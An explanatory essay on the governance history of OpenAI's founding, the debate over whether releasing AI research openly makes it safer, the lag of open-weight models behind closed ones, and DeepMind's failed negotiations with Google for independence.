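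In May he had wanted the researchers to get rich if the project worked. By June he wanted their financial gains to be "uncorrelated to what they build", which he thought would remove some of the conflict. They would get a competitive salary and shares in Y Combinator. A researcher whose fortune depended on a new AI system would have a reason to keep quiet if she found a fault in it a week before its release. If she owned shares in Y Combinator instead, she would lose almost nothing by reporting the fault, because their value depends on many start-ups.

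All five governors in the plan had made their careers in American technology companies. Altman did not suggest who would replace them or who could overrule them if they misjudged the good of the world. Musk replied "Agree on all" that night.

### Did the SpaceX meeting lead to OpenAI?

Mallaby, quoted in *Book review*, writes that people who wanted a single AGI project saw OpenAI's founding as the moment when "the serpent brought evil into the garden". He also charges that Musk and Reid Hoffman exploited what they had heard at the SpaceX meeting of DeepMind's oversight board, a claim that can be tested more closely against the emails.

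Musk received Altman's proposal for a rival laboratory on 25 May 2015 and agreed to the detailed plan, which included a foundation and five governors, on 24 June. The meeting at SpaceX took place on 14 August, so he did not get these ideas there.

But Musk's "Agree on all" did not commit him to funding the project, which still had no money, staff or legal form. That August, Greg Brockman, who had recently left his job as chief technology officer of the payments company Stripe, had dinner with Musk, Altman, Ilya Sutskever and a few others. OpenAI was then "just an idea", Brockman later wrote on his blog. So the SpaceX meeting may have persuaded Musk to pay for a laboratory he had so far only approved of. That would fit his chief of staff's recollection that Musk left the meeting thinking DeepMind's board was worthless.

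Mallaby's complaint is harder to dismiss in Hoffman's case, because Altman did not mention Hoffman in the May or June emails and Hoffman became a donor only after the meeting. But no released email shows either man passing on anything he had heard at SpaceX.

Musk's conflict of interest also looks worse given the timing. He had agreed to help govern a competitor seven weeks before he hosted DeepMind's oversight board, and Hassabis's anger in December suggests that Musk had not told him.

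### A second key

By October, according to The Verge, Altman was suggesting that Musk start with a $100 million commitment and asking whether Musk could give another $30 million over five years. Altman hoped to have Gates "locked down next week", but doubted that Mark Zuckerberg would contribute because Facebook had its own AI lab. Neither Gates nor Zuckerberg was among the donors OpenAI announced in December.

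In the same exchange, Altman proposed a Safety Board, which he called the "second key" for releasing anything dangerous. The phrase recalls nuclear missile crews, in which two officers must each turn a key to launch, so that one reckless or mistaken person cannot act alone. Altman and Musk would be the first two members and might add three more over the next year.

Requiring separate approval for releases is a useful check only if the people who give it are not the ones who decide what to build. Altman was organising the laboratory and Musk was its largest prospective donor, so at first they would have had most influence over both decisions. Later members could have corrected this, but only if Altman and Musk had chosen people willing to refuse them.

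Musk replied, "Let's discuss governance. This is critical." He did not want to fund something that then went in the wrong direction. Any large donor to a charity faces this risk, because a donation carries no voting rights and the donor cannot take it back. Musk's influence over the design was therefore greatest before he paid.

### A charity or a company?

Altman set out his next draft in an email of 20 November, which OpenAI (2024) published during the lawsuit. The laboratory would be a Delaware nonprofit called YC AI, with Altman, Musk and Sutskever on its board. The board would elect two outsiders by majority vote. The laboratory's bylaws would forbid releasing any technology that might compromise humanity's safety unless the board consented, and the researchers' employment contracts would refer to this rule.

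This draft gave the second key to the main board. Altman also addressed the danger that a single researcher might publish something harmful by mentioning the rule in employment contracts, so that doing so could be a breach of contract. But outsiders would have less influence than under the June plan, in which three of the five governors would have been people other than Altman and Musk, with no job in the laboratory. In November, only two of the five would be outsiders, and the other three would choose them.

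Musk objected to the link with Y Combinator because he thought the laboratory should be independent and that paying staff in Y Combinator stock as well as a salary "muddies the alignment of incentives". He suggested "a standard C corp [an ordinary American company] with a parallel nonprofit", but did not say how the two would divide the work or which would control the other.

Musk's complaint about incentives has some merit. A researcher who owned part of Y Combinator would gain if its start-ups did well, and might be tempted to give them early access to the laboratory's work. If the laboratory were a company, it could instead pay staff in its own shares, which would reward them for its success. But Altman had proposed Y Combinator stock so that researchers would not get richer from what they built.

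OpenAI cites this email as evidence that Musk questioned the nonprofit from the start. At the trial, its lawyer also asked him about his 2015 emails, and Musk complained that the questions were "designed to trick me" (Ortutay, 2026, *Elon Musk tells his side of OpenAI's beginnings in trial*).

Another email from that November complicates OpenAI's argument, because in it Musk proposed an "independent, pure play 501c3", the American tax category for charities, to spread the benefits of strong AI widely. It could run a surplus, but the money would go into its reserves. He probably wrote this after suggesting a company, because he had just had a "great call" with Brockman, and Brockman mentioned a call between them on 22 November. If so, Musk suggested a company and then a charity within a few days. He seems to have cared more about independence from Y Combinator than about either legal form.

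Musk also offered sensor data from Tesla, his car company, to the laboratory and suggested calling it Freemind, a name he thought conveyed the opposite of DeepMind's approach. He had apparently hoped to stay in the background, but now thought he would have to admit "real involvement".

### What reached the founding documents

Jonathan Levy signed OpenAI's certificate of incorporation on 8 December 2015, and its bylaws took effect on 4 January 2016. OpenAI's *Initial Registration Form* (2017), a filing with California's attorney general, includes both. The table compares them with the drafts. Where Altman and Musk did not name the danger they had in mind, the table gives the most likely one.

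| Feature of the drafts | Danger it addressed | Did it reach the certificate or bylaws? |
|---|---|---|
| A nonprofit owns the technology (May and June) | A company and its shareholders control AGI | Yes |
| Five people share control, some of them outsiders (June and November) | One person controls AGI | No; the board could have a single director |
| The head of the laboratory stays off the board (June) | The head judges their own work | No; by 2017 the president was also a director |
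| Pay does not depend on what researchers build (June) | Researchers gain by rushing or hiding faults | No, but the charity could not share its profits with staff |
| A Safety Board holds a "second key" (October) | The laboratory's leaders release something dangerous | No |
| The board must consent to dangerous releases (November) | Researchers release something dangerous without permission | No |
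| The laboratory is independent of Y Combinator (November) | Y Combinator controls it | Yes |
| The technology spreads widely (June to December) | A few people keep the power that AI gives | Partly; OpenAI would "seek to" open-source it "when applicable" |

OpenAI had strong protections against profit. It had no shares, and its certificate "irrevocably dedicated" its property to its charitable purposes. If it closed, any assets left after it paid its debts had to go to another charitable, educational or religious body, or to a government for public use. OpenAI also said in its 2016 application for tax exemption that it would keep ownership of any intellectual property it developed and did not plan to help develop commercial products, according to ABC News' *Documents show OpenAI's long journey from nonprofit to $157B valued company*.

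Under Altman's November draft, a researcher would have had to wait for the directors to vote before publishing dangerous code. The final bylaws left out this consent rule. The omission mattered because, although the board had power over everything OpenAI did and could still forbid a release, a researcher could now publish dangerous code unless the directors heard about it and stopped it. The directors could also set up a safety committee, but nothing required them to.

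A few votes could control OpenAI's board. The bylaws allowed between one and seven directors, who elected their own successors each year. A majority of the directors made a quorum, and a majority of those present could decide. On a full board of seven, four directors could hold a meeting and three of them could carry the vote.

The 2017 form lists three directors: Altman, Musk and Christopher Clark, who was also president. It lists Levy as secretary and treasurer. ABC News reports that OpenAI had four founding directors, so one may have left or the article may have counted Levy. Sutskever is not on the form, although Altman had planned to give him a seat. With three directors, any two could remove the third without giving a reason. This kept Musk from controlling OpenAI through his seat alone, but it gave the public no protection if two directors agreed on something reckless.

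OpenAI was legally independent of Y Combinator, which had no vote. In practice the two stayed close. Altman ran Y Combinator and co-chaired OpenAI, and OpenAI's official address was Y Combinator's in Mountain View.

The founding documents also left out Altman's promise to support regulation aggressively. Like most American charities, OpenAI agreed in its certificate not to make influencing legislation a substantial part of its work. In June Altman had planned to release a letter on regulation once the laboratory was under way, but the launch announcement did not mention regulation.

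### The purpose clause

In OpenAI's original certificate, the specific purpose was to provide "funding for research, development and distribution of technology related to artificial intelligence". The technology would benefit the public, and OpenAI would "seek to open source technology for the public benefit when applicable". The clause mentioned neither AGI nor safety, though many people describe OpenAI's founding purpose as ensuring that AGI benefits all of humanity.

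In April 2020, OpenAI amended its certificate to adopt the now familiar purpose "to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity", according to its court filing comparing the two versions (OpenAI, 2025). The amendment also replaced the aim of open-sourcing technology with an aim to "distribute it". The Verge says the 2020 wording was in the December 2015 certificate, but the copy that OpenAI sent to California in 2017 has the earlier text.

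The original clause was therefore firmer about sharing technology and much vaguer about what OpenAI was trying to build. Altman had already made AGI the project's mission in June 2015. But a court judging OpenAI's early conduct by its certificate would have had to ask whether it funded AI technology that benefited the public, which almost any competent AI laboratory could claim to do.

OpenAI also describes its mission in its yearly tax returns, and people can easily confuse that description with the one in the certificate. The programmer Simon Willison compared the returns and found that the phrase "general-purpose artificial intelligence" first appears in the 2021 return.

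### The billion dollars

On 22 November 2015 Brockman sent Musk a draft of the launch announcement. Musk wanted "a much bigger number than $100M", so that OpenAI would not sound hopeless beside Google and Facebook. He proposed announcing a $1 billion commitment and wrote, "This is real. I will cover whatever anyone else doesn't provide."

When OpenAI (2015) introduced itself on 11 December, it named nine donors: Altman, Brockman, Musk, Hoffman, Peter Thiel, the Y Combinator co-founder Jessica Livingston, Amazon Web Services, the Indian technology company Infosys, and YC Research, Y Combinator's nonprofit research arm. Together they had "committed $1 billion". Thiel had also been DeepMind's largest early investor. The Future of Life Institute (2015) published a copy of the announcement that day with the same list and total, so nobody added them to the web page later.

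OpenAI received about $133.2 million in charitable contributions between 2016 and 2020, or about 13% of the announced sum, according to the tax figures in its court filing. Musk gave about $38 million between December 2015 and May 2017, according to Ortutay. If nearly all of that is included in the filing's total, Musk gave a little under 30% and other donors gave roughly $95 million. LegalReader, citing The Guardian, puts his contribution at about 60% of OpenAI's early funding, which would make that funding about $63 million. Altman also lent OpenAI $10 million.

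Taken literally, Musk's promise would have left him owing about $900 million. Vinod Khosla, who invested in OpenAI, told Fortune (2026) that Musk had committed a billion dollars and then "reneged because he wanted to be in control, as far as I can tell". Musk's email supports the claim that he committed the money, although he promised only to cover what others did not give. The claim that he reneged because he wanted control is the opinion of an investor with a stake in Musk's competitor. Musk had set no deadline for the money, and OpenAI had announced that it would spend only "a tiny fraction" of it in the next few years. The billion-dollar pledge was immediately useful as a signal to recruits, whether or not anyone ever paid it.

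Musk's cash donations reached OpenAI indirectly, and this became an issue in his lawsuit. According to OpenAI, he gave cash to Y Combinator and to two donor-advised funds. A donor-advised fund is an account at a charity. The donor gets an immediate tax deduction and can recommend where the money goes, but the charity owns the money and can reject the recommendation. OpenAI's lawyers argued that Musk therefore had no right to sue over how OpenAI used the donations. The jury did not have to decide what rights the donations gave him, because it found in May 2026 that he had sued too late (OPB, *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk*, 2026).

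The bylaws could not keep OpenAI from depending on one rich donor, who could still put pressure on it by stopping his payments. Musk withheld his usual quarterly donation of $5 million in August 2017, while the founders were arguing about control.

### Why researchers joined

Altman had hoped to start with seven to ten people, and OpenAI launched with nine. Sutskever was the research director and Brockman was the chief technology officer. The others were Trevor Blackwell, Vicki Cheung, Andrej Karpathy, Durk Kingma, John Schulman, Pamela Vagata and Wojciech Zaremba.

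Brockman, an engineer, had long been interested in AI. In *My path to OpenAI*, he recalls reading Alan Turing during a gap year after high school and trying to write a chatbot, which could talk convincingly only about the weather. Lopatto (2026), who covered the trial for The Verge, reports Brockman's testimony that when he was leaving Stripe, he told Altman he was thinking of doing "an AI thing", and Altman said he was too. Brockman also testified that the two of them talked about AGI with Musk at a dinner in Menlo Park in the summer of 2015.

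Sutskever was the most important recruit and the hardest to secure. He had helped produce the 2012 ImageNet result and had a well-paid job at Google. He also worried that Musk, as a donor, would have power that did not come from the bylaws. In texts to Brockman, he imagined Musk spending half a day a week with them and making the work very stressful, which would be hard to stop "since he'll be bankrolling it".

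Musk and Brockman each told the jury that he himself had been central to recruiting Sutskever. According to Local News Matters, Brockman testified that Sutskever would agree to leave Google and then waver, until a last-minute text brought a yes. The emails also support a late decision. On launch day Musk asked Altman whether Sutskever had "come back with a solid yes", and Altman answered at 12:15 pm, with the announcement due at 1:30, that Sutskever had just given his word. Musk seems not to have handled the final conversation himself, but he had offered to call anyone who was uncertain, and his money made the job possible.

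OpenAI's first offers were for $175,000 a year, far below what the largest companies paid their best researchers, so pay was not the main attraction. Musk presented this as a virtue in his draft of the announcement, writing that "the pay is low compared to what others will offer". The published version replaced those words with "the work is difficult".

On the morning of the launch, Altman heard that DeepMind planned to make everyone at OpenAI massive counteroffers the next day. DeepMind's staff, he wrote, were "literally cornering people" at NIPS, the field's main conference. He asked Musk whether he could raise everyone's pay by between $100,000 and $200,000. By Brockman's account, OpenAI gave the founding staff another $100,000 each the day after the launch, a 57% increase, and asked them to personally promise to ignore all counteroffers.

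In February 2016 Brockman explained OpenAI's pay terms to Musk. Founding staff earned $275,000 and received 0.25% of Y Combinator's stock. New recruits would get $175,000 and a yearly bonus of $125,000, which they could take as stock in Y Combinator or SpaceX. Brockman treated the bonus as equivalent to 0.12% of Y Combinator, a stake he expected to be worth about $750,000 in eight years. Staff could not sell the stock until then, so he discounted its value by 20% a year, which gives about $126,000 ($750,000 × 0.8⁸).

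These terms kept only part of Altman's June plan. The value of Y Combinator stock still did not depend on what OpenAI built, but the size of the bonus depended on a performance review, so a researcher could earn more by producing better results. SpaceX stock also gave staff a financial interest in another of Musk's companies.

Competitors still paid more. Brockman told Musk that Google paid Ian Goodfellow, a researcher he wanted, $165,000 in cash and $600,000 in stock a year. Another candidate earned $800,000 a year at Facebook and worried about taking such a large pay cut. Musk told Brockman to offer more, because OpenAI would otherwise "get whipped by Deepmind".

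People who turned down such sums probably did so partly because they believed in the project. Altman reported on launch day that the staff felt great and were saying that DeepMind did not have "do the right thing" on its side. He had a motive to sound positive, since he was reassuring the main donor, but the pay gap makes his account plausible. The staff could also expect good colleagues, and OpenAI promised in its announcement to strongly encourage them to publish their work. Three weeks later, Sutskever told Musk that this openness helped with hiring.

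## Would sharing AI research openly make it safer?

Openness helped OpenAI recruit, but its founders also presented it as a safety measure. On launch day, the journalist Steven Levy published an interview with Musk and Altman, *How Elon Musk and Y Combinator Plan to Stop Computers From Taking Over* (2015), which reported that OpenAI vowed to make its results public and its patents royalty-free. Six days later, the psychiatrist Scott Alexander quoted much of the interview in *Should AI Be Open?* (2015), a post on his blog Slate Star Codex, and argued that OpenAI's policy of openness could help destroy the human race.

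### The founders' argument

If a laboratory gives away its discoveries, many people can build AI of roughly equal power, and no single owner can dominate the rest. Some people will still use AI to do harm, but everyone else will have AI too and can stop them.

Levy asked whether OpenAI would be empowering "Dr. Evil". Musk said the founders had debated this "quite a bit". Altman answered that society can keep its criminals in check because most people are good, and he expected many AIs to restrain bad actors in the same way. He was more worried about a single AI far more powerful than anything else, because nothing could stop it if it went wrong or a villain got hold of it. He expected OpenAI to eventually build AI that surpasses human intelligence, and said it would still be "open source and useable by everyone".

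The argument assumes that people can control the AIs they own, and that defending against an AI is about as easy as attacking with one. It also assumes that AI improves slowly enough for others to use a discovery before the leader gets too far ahead.

### Alexander's objection

Alexander thought Dr. Amoral was a greater worry than Dr. Evil. He imagined a race between Dr. Good, who tests an AI until he is confident it is safe, and Dr. Amoral, who only wants to finish first. Skipping the tests saves time, so Dr. Amoral wins if the two are otherwise equal. Dr. Good can test without losing only if he has a lead, perhaps because the best researchers have joined him. If he publishes everything he learns, Dr. Amoral can download the plans and switch on the machine while Dr. Good is still testing. Openness therefore risks "letting the most careless person in the world determine the speed" of research.

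This danger is greatest if safe AI is harder to build than unsafe AI and if there is a hard takeoff, meaning a sudden jump in ability. In Alexander's example, an AI is as smart as a cow on 1 January and is building a ring around the sun by 1 February. He thought such a jump was plausible because evolution took about twenty million years to get from cows to hominids with spears, but people went from spears to nuclear weapons in a few tens of thousands of years. The comparison is weak evidence because much of the later advance came from accumulated knowledge rather than better brains.

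Alexander accepted that OpenAI's plan made most sense if AI improved slowly. But he thought it was hardly needed in that case, because a government would notice a company that had become, say, a quarter as powerful as itself and would step in. This part of his argument is less convincing because it depends on the government being able and willing to act, and government intervention offers no protection if the government itself abuses AI. Alexander also argued that even rule by Google would be a much smaller disaster than human extinction.

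The computer scientist Bill Hibbard answered Alexander in March 2016 in *A Defense of Humans for Transparency in Artificial Intelligence* (Hibbard, 2016). He predicted that the first human-level AI would need large-scale computing. If he was right, most people who downloaded the plans could not use them, though a careless company or government still could.

### Hassabis writes to Musk

On 2 January 2016, Demis Hassabis emailed Musk to congratulate him on landing a Falcon 9 rocket. He then asked whether Musk realised that open-sourcing AI was no "panacea" for safety. He called OpenAI's approach "actually very dangerous", linked to Alexander's post and asked for Musk's counter-arguments. The sender's name was blacked out when the exchange first became public in 2024, but the trial exhibits listed by The Verge and the copy in Internal Tech Emails (2026) identify him as Hassabis.

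Musk forwarded the email to his co-founders, and Ilya Sutskever agreed with Alexander that if there was a hard takeoff and safe AI was harder to build than unsafe AI, open-sourcing everything would help "someone unscrupulous with access to overwhelming amount of hardware". He proposed that OpenAI share less as it got closer to building AI. He took the "Open" in its name to mean that everyone should benefit from AI once it existed, and thought it was "totally OK to not share the science". For the time being, he considered sharing everything the right strategy "for recruitment purposes". Musk replied "Yup" less than an hour after Hassabis had sent his email.

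Three weeks earlier, Altman had told Levy that anything OpenAI developed would be available to everyone. In private, the founders had never planned to share everything. In June 2015 Altman expected an ongoing conversation about what to open-source, and his November draft required the board's consent for dangerous releases.

The founders made some of their reservations public. In answers he drafted for a Wired article in March 2016, Greg Brockman said that giving away research was best in the short term but that it might later be better not to share a dangerous technology immediately. That May, Google's policy staff asked to speak to him, apparently fearing that OpenAI would make all closed AI look wrong. According to The Verge, Brockman told Musk he planned to reassure them that OpenAI had no problem with companies keeping their AI proprietary.

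In his 2024 lawsuit, Musk accused OpenAI of becoming a "closed-source de facto subsidiary" of Microsoft (Fortune, 2024). In response, OpenAI (2024) quoted his "Yup" as evidence that he knew its mission did not require it to open-source AGI. The email supports that claim, but Sutskever had justified secrecy as protection against unsafe AI, so Musk's reply does not show that he also accepted secrecy for commercial reasons.

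### Which kinds of openness help?

The fullest early analysis came from Bostrom, in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development*, published in 2017. All three of DeepMind's founders commented on the paper, and Bostrom called his conclusions tentative. He pointed out that a laboratory can be open about some things and secret about others, and that the effects differ:

| What a laboratory shares | Effect in the near term | Effect as superintelligence approaches |
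|---|---|---|
| Scientific findings and source code | Good: useful techniques spread faster | Probably bad: the race becomes closer |
| Safety methods and risk analysis | Good | Good, unless they reveal too much about how to build the AI |
| Capabilities and forecasts | Good | Mixed: society can prepare, but competitors may race harder |
| Goals and governance | Good | Good: competitors who trust the leader have less reason to rush |

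The main long-term harm of sharing research openly is that it makes the race between laboratories closer. If every laboratory has the same algorithms, the leader can be ahead only in computers and data, so its lead shrinks. It then has less time to pause for safety work, which was also why Hassabis wanted one project well ahead of the rest. A close race also discourages safeguards that reduce performance. If a safe AI runs a hundred times slower than an unsafe one, a team that is barely ahead would lose its lead by using it.

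Openness also lets more teams compete, and one reckless team may be enough to cause a disaster. *OpenAI makes humanity less safe* applied this concern to OpenAI, arguing that DeepMind had at least put resources into safety research, but nobody knew who else might use what OpenAI published.

Bostrom agreed with OpenAI's founders that openness makes it less likely that a small group will monopolise the benefits of AI. But he found an exception, which he illustrated with a model. Suppose an AI requires several key ideas, and each researcher finds any given idea at a rate of *r* per year. A team of *n* researchers then has a 1 − e^(−*rny*) chance of finding that idea within *y* years. If *r* is 0.1, a lone researcher has a 9.5% chance in one year and a team of ten has a 63% chance. When one idea is missing, the team is about seven times as likely as the lone researcher to succeed that year. When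 three are missing, it is about 290 times as likely, because its advantages on each idea multiply.

Secrecy therefore favours large teams, which can find every necessary idea themselves, while openness gives a small group a realistic chance of finding the last one. If computers powerful enough to run a superintelligence are already common by then, that small group could take control of the future, which is what OpenAI's founders wanted to prevent. If computers are scarce, whoever owns the most has the advantage. Andrej Karpathy made a similar point in an early 2018 email to Musk, which was released at the trial. He warned that OpenAI's open research might be helping Google "for free", since Google could easily copy any advance and use it on a larger scale.

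Bostrom also doubted that many AIs would keep one another in check. Laboratories that share code may build AIs with the same flaw, which could all fail together. Defence can also be harder than attack. If anyone can cheaply engineer a microbe that devastates the natural environment, and protection against it is prohibitively expensive, one malicious laboratory could do damage that even a thousand responsible ones could not prevent.

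Openness also has safety benefits. Developers can deceive themselves about safety more easily than about performance, because a weak system soon fails its tests while a dangerous one may not. Outside researchers are more likely to notice the problem, but they need access. How someone weighs these effects depends partly on whose interests they count. Almost 1% of the world's population dies each year, so people alive today could gain a great deal if openness helped AI cure diseases sooner. If future generations count equally, a short delay matters much less than avoiding extinction.

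Sutskever's plan to share research openly at first and stop later avoids much of the danger, since today's discoveries will probably have spread anyway by the time superintelligence is near. But Bostrom pointed out that a laboratory that can stop sharing whenever it likes has not credibly committed to sharing the benefits of advanced AI, and outsiders have less reason to trust it.

Krakovna (2016) noted in *Clopen AI* that AI safety researchers disagreed among themselves about sharing AI research openly. Krakovna also thought many people were justifiably afraid of leaving AGI in a few hands.

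### What OpenAI released

OpenAI shared a lot at first. In 2016 it published nearly half a dozen research papers and released Gym, a free set of tools for testing reinforcement learning programs. In its April 2018 Charter, a statement of principles, OpenAI said it published most of its AI research but expected safety and security concerns to reduce this in future. It planned to share more research on safety, policy and standards instead. This position was close to both Sutskever's email and Bostrom's advice.

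OpenAI first applied this policy prominently in February 2019 with GPT-2, a program that wrote text by repeatedly predicting the next word. A neural network's weights are the strengths of its connections, and anyone who has them can run the trained network without paying to train it again. OpenAI released a version with 124 million weights but held back the full version, with 1.5 billion, because it feared people would use it for fake news, spam and impersonation. It released larger versions in May and August and the full one in November, after finding no strong evidence of misuse.

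Critics accused OpenAI of exaggerating GPT-2's danger to get publicity. Two recent graduates built and released their own model of the same size that August, so withholding GPT-2 delayed access to such a model by only about six months. OpenAI used that time to study misuse and ways to detect machine-written text, which was a sensible use of the delay even though GPT-2 turned out to be fairly harmless.

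OpenAI described GPT-3 in detail in 2020 but did not release its weights. It sold access over the internet and gave Microsoft an exclusive licence. Musk told Altman that the company should avoid looking hypocritical and "at least change the name". In March 2023 OpenAI withheld even GPT-4's size, training data and training method, citing competition and safety. Sutskever had not included competition in his 2016 argument, and outsiders could not tell how much of the secrecy was due to competition.

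OpenAI later moved back a little toward openness. In January 2025, after the Chinese company DeepSeek released a strong open-weight model, whose weights anyone can download, Altman said that OpenAI had been on the wrong side of history about open source. That August, OpenAI released two open-weight language models, its first since GPT-2. Before the release, its researchers retrained the larger one to be as dangerous as possible in biology and hacking, and judged that it still fell below the company's threshold for high risk. OpenAI's strongest models, including GPT-6 Astra in 2026, remained closed.

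### Open-weight models in late 2026

By December 2026 the best open-weight models were only months behind the best closed ones. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) measured how long open models took to match closed models' scores, and found that Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, was 93 days behind. Epoch AI, a research organisation, put the average lag since January at four months. *How far behind are open models?* found a gap of four to six months on public tests and eight to ten on private ones. The private tests are probably more reliable, because developers cannot train their models on the questions.

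According to *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Willison, 2026), Kimi scored 55 at its October launch on an index run by the testing firm Artificial Analysis, ahead of GPT-6 Astra at 53 and behind only Claude Opus 5.5 at 58.

These results partly support OpenAI's founders. Many people can now use AI nearly as capable as the best on sale, and no company has kept a long lead over the others. OpenAI's openness cannot be the main reason, because open-weight models stayed close even after the company stopped explaining how it built its best systems. Closed models still gain new abilities first, which leaves open ones in what the newsletter Interconnects calls "perpetual catch-up". In a hard takeoff, a lead of a few months could still be decisive.

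No hard takeoff has happened, so Alexander's main prediction remains untested. But some evidence suggests that attackers can sometimes use an open model before defenders are ready. In October 2026, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reported that the model GLM 5.3 could turn published security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users received the update. Their own AI would not have protected those users, because they were still waiting for the update.

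The figures also support Bostrom's concern about pauses. With an average lag of four months, a company that paused for six months to make its AI safe could expect open-weight models to catch up before it finished. It could not prevent this by keeping its own research secret, because other companies would continue to release theirs.

*Beyond the Binary* (2026) proposes a compromise in which developers release a model more openly the safer they can show it to be. This resembles the release rule in Altman's November 2015 draft, but with a range of options between secrecy and full release. Developers would have to assess a model's safety before publishing its weights, since they cannot recall downloaded copies. They would also have to judge how dangerous the model could become if someone else retrained it.

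## Why could DeepMind not regain its independence?

From 2015 to 2021, DeepMind's founders tried to regain control of their research. They negotiated with Google and its parent company, Alphabet, for a legal structure that would keep any single company from controlling AGI. The talks, code-named Project Mario, twice produced detailed terms but failed.

The main source for Project Mario is Mallaby, who interviewed Demis Hassabis and Mustafa Suleyman. Both men had wanted the talks to succeed, and Google has said little in public, so its side of the story is less detailed.

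### Six years of offers

In August 2015 Google announced that a parent company, Alphabet, would own Google and a group of separate businesses with their own chief executives. Alphabet offered to make DeepMind one of these businesses. This would have separated DeepMind from Google, but Alphabet would still have owned all of DeepMind's shares and could have appointed all its directors.

The founders wanted a board that Alphabet could not control. The proposed board had nine members: three from DeepMind, three from Alphabet and three independent. In 2016 the two sides had a term sheet, which outlines a deal but is usually not binding.

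Sundar Pichai, Google's new chief executive, objected, and he had an obvious commercial reason. *Google DeepMind*, a 2023 announcement by Pichai and Hassabis, described Google as "an AI-first company since 2016". Such a company would be unlikely to want its best-known AI researchers to answer to a board on which it held a minority of the votes.

The founders then planned to leave and start again with $5 billion of outside money. Reid Hoffman, who had attended the SpaceX meeting of DeepMind's oversight board and later donated to OpenAI, promised $1 billion. The founders now had their first credible alternative to Google since the sale.

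The founders stayed and kept negotiating. In 2017 they told staff that DeepMind would become a "global interest company", a category that does not exist in British law. According to The Verge's *DeepMind reportedly lost a yearslong bid to win more independence from Google*, they suggested a nonprofit legal structure because they thought no single corporation should control such powerful AI. In Britain this would usually mean a company limited by guarantee.

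By 2018 the terms included $15 billion for DeepMind over ten years. The average of $1.5 billion a year was more than twice DeepMind's 2019 loss of £477 million (about $660 million). But the deal never took effect, and in late April 2021 DeepMind told its staff that the talks were over, as Parmy Olson reported in The Wall Street Journal the following month. A DeepMind spokesperson said only that the company had explored different structures within Alphabet and was proud to have "operational autonomy".

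### Nine votes

A majority on a nine-member board is five votes. If DeepMind's three members voted together and Alphabet's three did the same, each side would need two of the three independents to win. The independents would therefore decide every dispute between the two companies, though they could not pass a motion on their own.

Suppose Alphabet wants to release a new system and DeepMind wants to hold it back. If each independent is equally likely to vote either way, Alphabet wins half the time. One changed loyalty would make a large difference, as these invented cases show:

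| Situation | Votes Alphabet can count on | Independents it still needs | Chance that Alphabet wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each side votes together | 3 | 2 of 3 | 50% |
| One independent always supports Alphabet | 4 | 1 of the other 2 | 75% |
| One DeepMind member supports Alphabet | 4 | 1 of 3 | 87.5% |
| Two independents always support Alphabet | 5 | None | 100% |

The right to choose and replace the independent members therefore mattered more than any single seat. DeepMind's side also had to stay united for years, and it did not. Suleyman, who had pressed hardest for outside oversight in 2014, moved to Google in 2019. He later left for the investment firm Greylock, according to Silicon UK's *DeepMind Co-Founder Suleyman Departs For Investment Firm*.

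### What Google owned

As DeepMind's only shareholder, Google could replace its directors and rewrite its constitution. The nine-member board would have been secure only if Google had given up its shares or signed a contract that limited how it could use them.

Even a secure board would have depended on things that belonged to Google, starting with the staff's employment contracts. Researchers could resign, but the founders could not simply take them to a new company. Each person would have had to choose between a well-paid job at Google and a start-up. The founders also had money at stake. A source told Hodson that Alphabet had delayed by two years the date when they could leave with all their earnings from the sale.

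Google also owned DeepMind's inventions and code. In Britain an employer normally owns what its staff invent and the code they write as part of their work. If the founders had left, they could have used their expertise and anything DeepMind had published, but not its private code or patents. Alphabet could have licensed these to them in a negotiated separation, but only on terms it accepted.

The computers were probably the hardest thing to replace. At the 2019 rate, $5 billion would have covered DeepMind's losses for about seven and a half years. If losses had kept growing by about 30% a year, as they had since 2017, the money would have lasted between four and five years from the start of 2019. DeepMind would also have risked losing its main customer, Alphabet, whose other companies it had billed £54 million in 2017.

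If the nine-member board had existed and had voted six to three to delay a powerful system for a year, Alphabet could have respected the vote and then offered DeepMind fewer chips in the next budget. It could also have asked Google Brain, its other large AI laboratory, to build a similar system, because DeepMind's board would have had no authority there. A guaranteed $15 billion would have made DeepMind less vulnerable to budget cuts, but it would not have stopped Alphabet from turning to Google Brain.

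### Google's reasons

According to The Verge's summary of Olson's report, Google told DeepMind that a nonprofit structure made no sense after Google had invested so much money. This is a reasonable commercial argument, since under the proposed terms Alphabet would have paid $15 billion and received three of nine votes.

DeepMind's losses were already attracting attention. Hodson reported that Alphabet's chief financial officer, Ruth Porat, was known for cutting back unprofitable projects, and that AI researchers wondered privately whether DeepMind would be "Porated". DeepMind could point to savings, such as those from a program that helped cool Google's data centres more efficiently. But a Google employee told Hodson that DeepMind publicised such work so that it could claim to be adding value.

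Larry Page, who ran Alphabet, was the DeepMind founders' best ally, and Hodson called him the closest thing Hassabis had to a boss. When Page stepped down in December 2019, Pichai, who had objected to the 2016 plan, took charge of Alphabet as well as Google and so had the final say.

Google could also argue that DeepMind was better off where it was. According to Axios' *How Google DeepMind is winning the AI financing race* (2026), the sale gave DeepMind a parent company with a huge income, which OpenAI and Anthropic still lacked. Ten years of funding fixed in 2018 might have looked generous at first but inadequate by the mid-2020s. Even Google reported in July 2026 that spending on equipment had turned its free cash flow negative for the first time since 2004 (Albergotti, 2026, *Demis Hassabis was shifting away from DeepMind CEO duties for a year*).

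None of this addresses the founders' worry that one company would control AGI. The more Google spent on DeepMind, the more reason it had to keep control, so money that helped the research also made independence less likely.

### The outside panels

While the talks went on, DeepMind and Google also tried panels of outside reviewers. Suleyman set one up in 2016 for DeepMind Health, which used the records of British hospital patients. One member, Mike Bracken, resigned in December 2017 because, according to people who spoke to Hodson, he thought the panel was closer to window-dressing than to real oversight. He had asked for the powers of a non-executive director, a board member who does not work for the company, and Suleyman reportedly scoffed at the request. DeepMind said it had no recollection of this.

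Julian Huppert, who led the panel, defended it by saying that it provided "more radical governance" than Bracken had expected, because its members could speak openly. An ordinary director has a duty of confidentiality and often cannot criticise the company in public, but can vote, which the panel could not do.

In November 2018, Google announced that it would absorb DeepMind's health division. Suleyman had promised two years earlier that patient data would never be linked to Google accounts, products or services. DeepMind said that no contracts had yet moved to Google and that none would without the hospitals' consent. The division's review panel could comment on the change but not prevent it, and was disbanded in the move.

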